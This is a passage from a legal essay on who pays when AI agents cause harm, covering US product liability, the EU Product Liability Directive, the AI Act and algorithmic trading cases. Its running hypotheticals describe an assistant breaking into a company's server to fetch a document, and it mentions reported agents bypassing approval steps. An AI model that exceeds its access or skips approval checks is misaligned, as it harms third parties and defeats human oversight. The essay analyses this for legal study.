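For now, this makes product liability a poor fit for AI agents that work on a screen, but it is far more useful when an agent controls a vehicle or harms someone's health.

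### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan doesn't rule out treating AI as a product but thinks product liability would leave large gaps. It applies only if someone sold or commercially distributed the product, so it doesn't cover stolen models or dangerous models that a developer gives to outside testers without properly vetting the testers. It almost certainly doesn't cover a model that a developer gives away with no commercial motive.

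Product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it excludes AI agents that companies use internally. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model to sell its other products on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother has no product claim, because the developer never sold or distributed that model. The same limit protects most deployers, because they use AI agents in their business without selling them. A stranger harmed by the agent would have to sue the deployer for negligence or sue the agent's maker.

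Courts could extend product liability rules to free or internal models. But everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model might then have to pay for harm caused by a flaw in the model.

Another objection is that design defect law directs juries to the wrong facts. Training finds a model's internal settings by trial and error, so the developer does not design each one. Asking a jury about an "alternative design" is confusing if the real complaint is that the developer tested too little. If employees failed to notice someone misusing a model, there may be no defect at all. Catherine Sharkey, a leading defender of product liability for AI, replies that choices about testing and training data can serve as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees but thinks juries may misjudge how much those choices matter. Claimants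 can usually add a negligence claim, but a California court has held that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in designing a vehicle whose design was not defective.

Ramakrishnan also criticizes the law's focus on consumers. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company that had made fertilizer of the kind used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their defect claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect, and the expectations of the people in the building did not count. AI agents could easily harm third parties in the same way while meeting their users' expectations. Andrew's assistant at the Australian gym did more for him than he probably expected, at the expense of the first person in the queue.

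The gaps in scope are a good reason not to rely on product liability alone, and Herbosch would also keep negligence, especially for users who know the risks. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a model that encourages clearly psychotic delusions. The worry that juries will be confused is still only a prediction. The focus on consumers is most serious a problem in states that rely on the consumer expectations test, since a jury that weighs risks against benefits can count the danger to strangers like Z. But Ramakrishnan warns that judges' ideas about what consumers expect can influence the risk-benefit test too.

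## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm that defective products cause to people. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product.

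A victim must still have suffered one of the few kinds of loss that the directive compensates, and these do not include most of the damage that AI agents do on a screen.

### Dates and national laws

The directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from December 9 to December 8. Without that change, neither directive would have covered a product launched on December 9.

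The cut-off is harder to apply to software that keeps changing. If Y had launched Alice's assistant in the spring of 2026, the old law would govern it at first. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can modify a product that much. A major upgrade in 2027 would therefore probably bring the assistant under the new rules, while a routine bug fix would not.

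Member states must also transpose the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve more states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4.

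If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company, because the directive itself binds only the state. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that this Act probably covers a smart fridge with built-in AI but not AI software supplied on its own. Alice's assistant could therefore count as a product in Belfast but not in London.

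### Software, information and open source

The directive treats software as a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Y could not argue, as it might in the United States, that the assistant is a service rather than a product because it runs on Y's servers.

Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, whose health column had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wagner 2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament, concludes that bad advice from a chatbot would also be excluded, even if it made someone ill. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, supports the exclusion, arguing that a test for defects is a poor way to weigh freedom of information against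 a person's reputation and privacy. This argument is convincing for defamation, but less so for a wrong dose of medicine, where nobody's reputation is at stake.

This limit should matter less for AI agents than for chatbots. A chatbot that tells a diabetic the wrong insulin dose has given information, while an agent that sets the wrong dose on a pump has caused harm through its operation, which the directive covers. Judge Conway made a similar distinction between words and design in *Garcia*.

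The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software without charge still counts as commercial if the supplier takes personal data in return and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for defects in that software, although the volunteers who wrote it are not.

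If volunteers publish a free assistant and users connect it to a paid AI model themselves, a victim could not sue the volunteers under the directive. The model's developer could be liable only if the model itself was defective, and the developer would probably blame the assistant.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that merely puts its brand on another company's AI agent therefore takes on a manufacturer's liability. In Alice's case, Y is the manufacturer of the assistant and the model's developer is the manufacturer of a component. A victim can sue both if a defect in the component made the assistant defective.

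If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can sue the fulfilment service provider, a company that handles warehousing, packaging or dispatch. These rules suit physical goods better than software. An American company that sells access to an AI agent over the internet needs no warehouse, so there may be none of these parties to sue unless it has appointed a representative. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name its own supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to an app store, but only if the store made it look to an average consumer as if the app came from the store or from someone under its control.

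The definition of a manufacturer also includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of a product that was never on sale. This narrows one of the gaps that Ramakrishnan found in American law. A developer that deployed an unreleased model on message boards to advertise its other products would probably have put that model into service. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither sold the product nor put it into service, as when an accident happens during a laboratory test. It is also exempt if thieves took the product before release.

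A deployer that only uses an AI agent it bought is not a manufacturer, but can become one by substantially modifying the agent. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it does two things:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

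A hospital that retrained a scheduling assistant to adjust patients' medication would easily meet this test. The dental clinic would not meet it by raising its AI agent's spending limit, because the maker provided that setting. It is less clear whether removing an approval step would meet the test. Much would depend on what the maker wrote in its risk assessment and whether it had agreed to the change. If the maker had agreed, the modification was within its control and it remains responsible for the result.

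### Judging a product that keeps changing

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the expectations of the public at large, not those of a particular buyer. The expectations of people who did not buy the product therefore count too, whereas those of the victims in the Oklahoma City fertilizer case did not.

A judge must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and the effect of other products likely to be connected to it. Foreseeable use includes use during ordinary lapses of concentration. Y's warning that its assistant might act unexpectedly would do little to protect Y from liability, since a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

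In deciding whether a product is defective, courts also consider any ability it has to learn or acquire new features after release. Under the directive's preamble, companies whose designs allow "unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for the harm it causes. The preamble guides judges but does not create rules of its own, so a victim must still prove that the product was less safe than the public could expect. Even so, Y would struggle to persuade a court that it should escape liability because the behaviour was unexpected.

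Courts normally judge a product by the standards of the day it went on sale. But a manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control of its product, and courts then apply the standards of the day that control ends. Y can replace the model behind Alice's assistant overnight, so a court would in effect ask whether the assistant was safe enough on the night of the break-in. If reliable approval buttons had become common since the launch, Alice and everyone else might by then be entitled to expect one, although a better product on the market does not by itself prove that Y's was defective.

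### Getting the evidence

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. To make that possible, the directive lets victims ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If they present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders disclosure, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

Under the order, a defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying what it holds, and the court can require the evidence in a form that a layperson can follow. For an AI agent, this might mean a readable account of what the assistant did that night alongside Y's test results, instead of a million lines of logs. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants if they need it to answer the claim.

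These powers will change some legal systems considerably. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that they exceed its existing rules on producing documents. But the directive gives victims a right to evidence only after they sue, and only from defendants. A victim who sues only Y cannot use the directive to obtain the developer's test reports, and may therefore have to sue both companies to learn which was at fault.

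### When a court must presume a defect

Disclosure may still leave a victim with thousands of pages and no explanation, so the directive adds five presumptions:

| What triggers it | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
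| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, in reasonably foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with such a defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of them.

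The mandatory safety rules may include duties under the EU's AI Act. They also include any legal duty to build in logging, so a manufacturer that left out required logs could face a presumption of defect. Wagner finds a contradiction between two articles of the directive, and expects the Court of Justice to have to resolve it. One article treats a product that lacks legally required safety as defective, while the other only presumes that it is.

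The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A booking assistant that hacks a server looks almost as clear. But if an assistant deletes a folder after its user tells it to "tidy up," the two sides could dispute whether it malfunctioned.

The last presumption is the most important for AI. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and a claimant can establish that difficulty without explaining how the system works. The claimant must still show that a defect is likely before the court will presume one, so the presumption helps mainly in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make excessive difficulty easier to prove,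 but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that.

### Which losses count

Only a human being can claim for their own damage under the directive. An insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can sue in their place, but a company cannot sue for losses of its own. The loss must begin with one of three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
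- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product damaged by a defective component that its manufacturer built in or allowed, and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the data are used for professional purposes.

Once one of these has happened, the victim can recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one drops that exclusion.

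The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, but it excludes data used for professional purposes at all. Suppose a freelance photographer uses one laptop for both work and private life, and an AI agent ruins the laptop and deletes its files. She can claim for the laptop because she didn't use it exclusively for work. She can also claim for her holiday pictures, but not for her clients' pictures or any file she used for both purposes. If she can restore the holiday pictures from a backup for free, she probably can't claim for them either.

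If an AI agent deletes a company's customer database, the company has no claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used for professional purposes. This is true even if the manufacturer admits the agent was defective and the loss runs to millions of euros.

The directive does not compensate anyone for pure economic loss. It would not help Heyneman with his sponsorship bill or the dental clinic with its gloves. It would also exclude the loss in Clyde & Co's example of a retailer that loses millions in Christmas sales because its AI system underestimated demand. Nor does it cover money that an AI agent loses from a customer's bank account. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

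Under the list, if a defective product causes a pile-up, the owner of a private car can claim for damage to the car, but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot claim for damage to the van. Wagner calls this result "absurd". Wagner traces the restriction to the consumer-protection origins of the 1985 directive and considers it outdated. Germany probably could not have removed it, because the Court of Justice struck down a similar French extension of the old directive.

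### Alice's case against the list

In Alice's case, a court would have good reason to find the assistant defective, and could presume it if necessary. None of the losses would qualify:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Z's downtime and financial loss | No | Z is a company, and its loss is purely economic |
| Publication of other customers' documents | No | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data |
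| Money those customers lost to identity thieves | No | Pure economic loss |
| Anything Alice must pay Z, or the value of a missed class | No | Pure economic loss |

The customers might have a claim under EU data protection law, which the directive does not change. They would most naturally sue whoever was responsible for the data, which could be Z itself.

A customer would have a claim if the facts were slightly different. If the intrusion had wiped a customer's only copies of family photographs, the customer could sue Y for the cost of restoring them. If no one could restore them, any compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law. A customer who developed a medically recognised anxiety disorder after the leak could claim for therapy and lost earnings if the defect caused the disorder. But that customer still couldn't recover the stolen money, because the theft did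 not result from the disorder.

### Defences and the undiscoverable defect

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Y couldn't, because the defence doesn't cover defects in software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The defence is available if the victim's loss occurred because the owner had not installed a safety update that the manufacturer supplied.

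The developer of the model has a better defence. The maker of a component is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer is therefore not liable if the defect was Y's failure to include an approval button. A manufacturer is also exempt if complying with the law made its product defective.

The most disputed defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, often called development risks. The manufacturer must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what its own engineers knew. The relevant time includes the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so Y may lose the defence if later research makes the defect discoverable while Y can still update its assistant. Published cases of AI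 agents bypassing approval steps already make this defence hard for Y to use.

Wagner knows of no manufacturer that has used the defence successfully in Germany in 40 years. That suggests the defence is narrow, but the record mostly involves physical goods. An AI model might have a harmful tendency that no existing test can detect, which is close to the situation the drafters had in mind. An AI company may therefore be the first to succeed with it.

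Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence. They may add new exclusions only for specific categories of product, and each exclusion must be proportionate and in the public interest. Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely, according to Reed Smith. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Wagner approves, arguing that an exclusion makes little sense unless it covers every kind of product. Two people with the same injury from the same AI agent could therefore get different results in Finland and Germany.

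### Dividing the bill

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A manufacturer that uses a small company's software may agree not to seek a contribution from that company. The agreement does not affect the victim's rights.

A court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage. The directive's example is a criminal who exploits a security hole in a defective product. If the assistant had wiped a stranger's photographs, Y could not pay less by blaming Alice's vague instructions, because Alice would be a third party. If the photographs were Alice's own, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own carelessness.

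Y's terms of use make users responsible for everything the assistant does. This clause would not protect Y against an injured person's claim under the directive, because neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude that liability. National law also cannot cap compensation.

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, so a company that keeps overhauling its AI agent could face new claims more than ten years after first releasing it.

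### Too little or too much

The case for the directive begins with its preamble, which calls liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology. Justice Traynor's reasons in *Escola* support the same conclusion for AI. Compared with the American rules, the directive also gives victims far more help with evidence, and they don't have to argue over whether software is a product.

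Businesses complain that the rules burden them excessively, discourage innovation and will encourage a claims industry. Wagner reports these objections and replies that companies should have raised them while the directive was being negotiated in Brussels. That reply is procedural and leaves the concern about presumptions unanswered. The opacity that excuses a victim from fully proving that Y's model was dangerous may also prevent Y from rebutting the presumption by showing that the model was safe.

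The usual response is that whoever sells something they cannot fully explain should bear the risk. The victim must also first show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. This seems right for a company large enough to buy insurance. It is harder on people like Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding tool and planned to start testing a first app with outside users in mid-December. Small developers have no exemption, and Januschewsky thinks the directive matters more to them than the AI Act does.

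The opposite criticism, that the directive covers too little, is stronger for AI agents, which mostly handle money, messages and business data. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address part of this problem, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, where the present directive is weak. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

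Kokalari's answer does not meet the complaint, because rules for companies do not by themselves compensate the people those companies harm. The withdrawn proposal would not have guaranteed compensation either. Wagner describes it as adding rights to evidence and presumptions of causation to claims under national tort law. Z could have used those in a negligence claim, but national law would still have decided whether its downtime counted as a loss. French law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss, while Germany's general rule on negligence protects listed interests, such as health and property, but not money alone.

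## What the EU AI Act adds to a civil claim

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not fill this gap. It sets rules for how companies build, document and supervise certain AI systems. Public authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules, but none of the money goes to a victim such as Z. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

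The AI Act gives victims no general right to damages. By contrast, Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. Someone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it, and consumer organizations can bring collective actions, but a claim for money still needs a basis in another law. The Act's preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves existing rights to compensation "unaffected and fully applicable."

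A breach of the Act can still strengthen a claim under another law, but only if the Act applied to the AI agent when the harm occurred.

### Which AI agents the Act covers

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before anything like Alice's assistant was on sale, and the Act does not define an AI agent. In *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover what agents do autonomously.

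The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) treats the question as settled, although the Commission calls its views "only preliminary." The Commission is probably right. The Act defines an AI system as one that runs with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs, including decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments." Software that navigates a booking site easily fits that definition.

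Most of the duties that would help a claimant apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. An AI agent that sets the dose on an insulin pump could qualify. A system is also generally high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

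Booking a gym class is on neither list, but Alice's assistant may still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system that its maker presents as broadly useful as high-risk unless the maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Y's terms forbid only illegal activities, so they allow legal high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Excluding those uses in the terms would not be enough if Y's advertising suggested that the assistant could be used for them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers several agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so an employer could not avoid the rules by splitting the screening among them.

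Taken literally, this would make almost every general assistant high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's description of the category as limited. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge might well read the Act more narrowly.

Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Nearly all models behind AI agents are general-purpose. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must document the model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the developer knew that its model often skipped requests for confirmation and kept this from Y, it may have broken that rule.

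Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models based partly on their autonomy or use of tools.

### Duties that matter in a lawsuit

Y is the provider in Alice's case because the Act gives that name to the company that puts an AI system on the market. Alice has no duties as a deployer because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

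Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but victims have three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. Someone who discovers a leak in the eighth month may find that the company has already lawfully deleted the relevant log.

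Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires a human to approve every action, so an employer that leaves an agent running overnight has not automatically broken the Act.

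The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk. A claimant can point to a breach of these specific duties. For example, if the instructions require a recruiter to review each rejection and the employer lets the agent send rejections by itself, the applicant does not need a machine learning expert to show what went wrong.

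Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the dental clinic takes an assistant sold only for ordering supplies and uses it to rank job applicants. The clinic becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet design duties that it probably doesn't understand. The original provider must normally help by supplying documents, explaining known failures and giving technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A careful seller will specify this, so the clinic will have to meet its duties without the seller's help. Becoming a provider under the AI Act does not by itself make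 the clinic a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, though the same modification may satisfy both tests.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date did not change. The Omnibus also puts "Agentic AI" on a list of emerging technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, but this creates no new duties for companies that sell agents.

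Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. If a company has lawfully put one unit on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

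The exemption should matter less for AI agents than for machines, because companies often replace the model behind an agent. But it is unclear which updates will count as significant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the related concept of substantial modification.

### A breach as grounds for presuming a defect

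The Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a missing log or a design that nobody can supervise could trigger that presumption.

Until then, those duties do not bind anyone, so a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them. A patient injured by a faulty insulin agent in 2027 would need to rely on another presumption, such as the one for obvious malfunctions, or on a breach of the separate rules on medical devices. For a product covered by the exemption for older systems, the duties might not apply for as long as its design stays the same. This presumption never helps Z, because the directive does not cover Z's losses.

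### A breach of a protective statute

German law might allow a claim for financial loss. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaching a statute that is intended, at least in part, to protect individuals like the claimant against the kind of harm they suffered. The claimant can then recover even for pure economic loss, which section 823(1), the general rule on negligence, does not cover.

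It is unsettled whether the AI Act's duties qualify. German courts changed their answer to a similar question after the diesel emissions scandal. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle approval did not protect buyers from purchasing a car they would not have wanted. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules do protect individual buyers. The German court then allowed claims for 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even where the manufacturer had only been careless.

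The AI Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring agent rejects a woman because of her disability, she could argue convincingly that the oversight rules exist partly for her benefit. Z's argument is weaker because business lost during downtime does not obviously fall under any of those aims. Z could reply that property is also a fundamental right, but a court that accepted this would have trouble saying which financial losses the Act does not protect against.

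Claimants cannot yet use this route for the high-risk duties, because those duties have been postponed and a company cannot breach them until they apply. The postponement does not affect the Act's bans on certain practices, most of which have applied since February 2025. One forbids AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people, and another forbids AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as old age. If a shopping agent used deceptive techniques to push an elderly man into ruinous purchases, he could already argue that its provider had breached a protective statute.

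Other laws may also support a civil claim. *AI Agents Under EU Law (2026)* lists several that bind providers alongside the AI Act, including the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

### The Act as evidence of reasonable care

A duty that is not yet in force can still help show what a careful company would have done. The think tank Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that courts consider industry practice, official guidance and legal requirements when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. Clyde & Co also expects courts to examine testing, human oversight and risk assessments in both English and EU claims.

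The EU wrote automatic logging into law in 2024, so a company sued over harm caused by an AI agent could hardly call it an unusual precaution. The company would reply that the EU gave businesses until the end of 2027 to comply. That argument is good for duties that depend on missing standards or certification bodies, but poor for simpler ones, because a company can save a log or assign someone to watch an agent without a European standard.

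The Act can also serve as evidence in a case about a system that is not high-risk, but it should carry less weight there because the legislature chose not to impose the duty on such systems. Complying with the Act is not a complete defence. German courts often treat safety regulations as a minimum, so a company that knows of a particular danger may have to do more than they require.

### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

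The European Commission acknowledged in the preamble to its draft *AI Liability Directive* (September 2022) that safety rules such as the AI Act "do not provide individual relief" to people harmed by AI. The draft would have made claims easier to prove without changing each country's definitions of fault and damage.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system before the victim sued. If the victim had tried and failed to get the evidence from the defendant, the court could also have ordered other companies with duties under the AI Act to disclose it. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. The Product Liability Directive allows neither kind of order.

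The draft also contained a presumption about causation. A court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the AI system did, or failed to do, if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system's output.
3. The output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage.

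For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. It would usually not have applied to private users like Alice unless they had materially interfered with how the system operated.

This could have changed the result for Z, who failed the "but for" test because the approval button in the experiment cut break-ins only from 30 to 20 in every 1,000 attempts. Under the draft, a court might have found it reasonably likely that the missing button influenced the assistant, and Y would then have had to disprove the link. The preamble gives the example of showing that the fault could not have caused the damage, but the experiment does not show that. Z would still have had to prove that Y was careless and had breached the right kind of duty.

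The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive and formally did so in October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* attributes the decision to a lack of agreement and to calls for simpler digital regulation. The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposal "premature and unnecessary" (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Poland, which then chaired meetings of the member states' ministers, had wanted to continue working on it.

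Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Her complaint has some basis, though it is odd given that the Commission had justified the proposal in 2022 as a remedy for fragmentation. The draft let countries keep rules that were more favourable to claimants, so businesses would still have faced 27 liability laws, with a few common rules on evidence. The committee's criticism that the proposal was premature also looks stronger after the Omnibus, since several of the draft's provisions depended on high-risk duties that will not apply before December 2027.

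The case against withdrawal is that nothing replaced even those common rules. *Closing the gap* (Arenos Karsten, 2025) argues that EU law concentrates on preventing harm and does little to compensate people when prevention fails. The Commission had also estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market by reducing legal uncertainty for businesses.

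The critics have the better argument when it comes to harm by AI agents. The draft covered any victim, including companies, and any type of damage that national law recognized. The surviving directive does not cover Z or most purely digital losses.

### What is left to 27 national laws

After the withdrawal, the Commission said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. For now, national law governs most claims by companies, claims for purely financial loss, and claims against careless deployers that are not manufacturers.

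Courts in the EU normally apply the tort law of the country where the damage occurred. If one break-in harms businesses in several countries, the same carelessness could therefore lead to different results. If Z's loss occurred in France, Z would have to prove Y's fault, its own loss and the causal link, but the French Civil Code does not limit claims to a list of protected interests that excludes financial ones.

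In Germany, Z would first have to overcome the limited list of protected interests in section 823(1). Courts also protect an established business, but only against interference directed at the business itself, and the assistant was merely trying to fetch a document. Z could instead rely on the criminal laws against unauthorised access to data and computer sabotage, which suit a hacking victim better as protective statutes than the AI Act does. But those crimes require intent, and neither Alice nor anyone at Y intended the break-in.

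## Whose knowledge counts: the algorithmic trading cases

Many legal rules besides those German crimes depend on what someone knew or intended. Fraud, for example, generally requires a person who knows that a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. A party that made a mistake in a contract can sometimes get out of the contract if the other side knew about the mistake. Software knows nothing in the ordinary sense, so a court has to find a person with the relevant state of mind and decide whether that person's knowledge counts.

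Deciding whose knowledge counts is fairly easy when an AI agent follows its instructions, because a court can "look through" the agent, as IMDA puts it, to whoever gave them. If the agent departs from its instructions, it may do something that no human intended. Judges have already faced a version of this problem in financial markets, where programs trade with each other in fractions of a second and people learn about the deals afterwards.

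The simplest case is the Tenth Circuit's even older *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), in which the insurer asked the US federal courts to declare that it owed nothing on a car policy. The policy had lapsed before the customer's accident, but State Farm's computer later reinstated it from a date that covered the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but the appeals court held the company to the policy, reasoning that a computer works only with the information and directions that people give it.

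State Farm was trying to avoid the consequences of its own computer's mistake. A case is harder to decide when the legal effect of one side's mistake depends on what the other side knew, and the other side also acted through a computer.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

That problem arose in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. A program placed Quoine's orders using prices copied from other exchanges.

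On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update this program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders. It produced no error message because that setting was switched off. Over the next six days, customers used up all but a few of the existing orders.

Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts using the few remaining orders and calculated that they might be unable to repay. It then automatically bought ether for them with bitcoin at the best price available.

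The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software, written almost entirely by its director Maxime Boonen, normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had added a fallback price to keep the software running if there were no usable orders. He set it at 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

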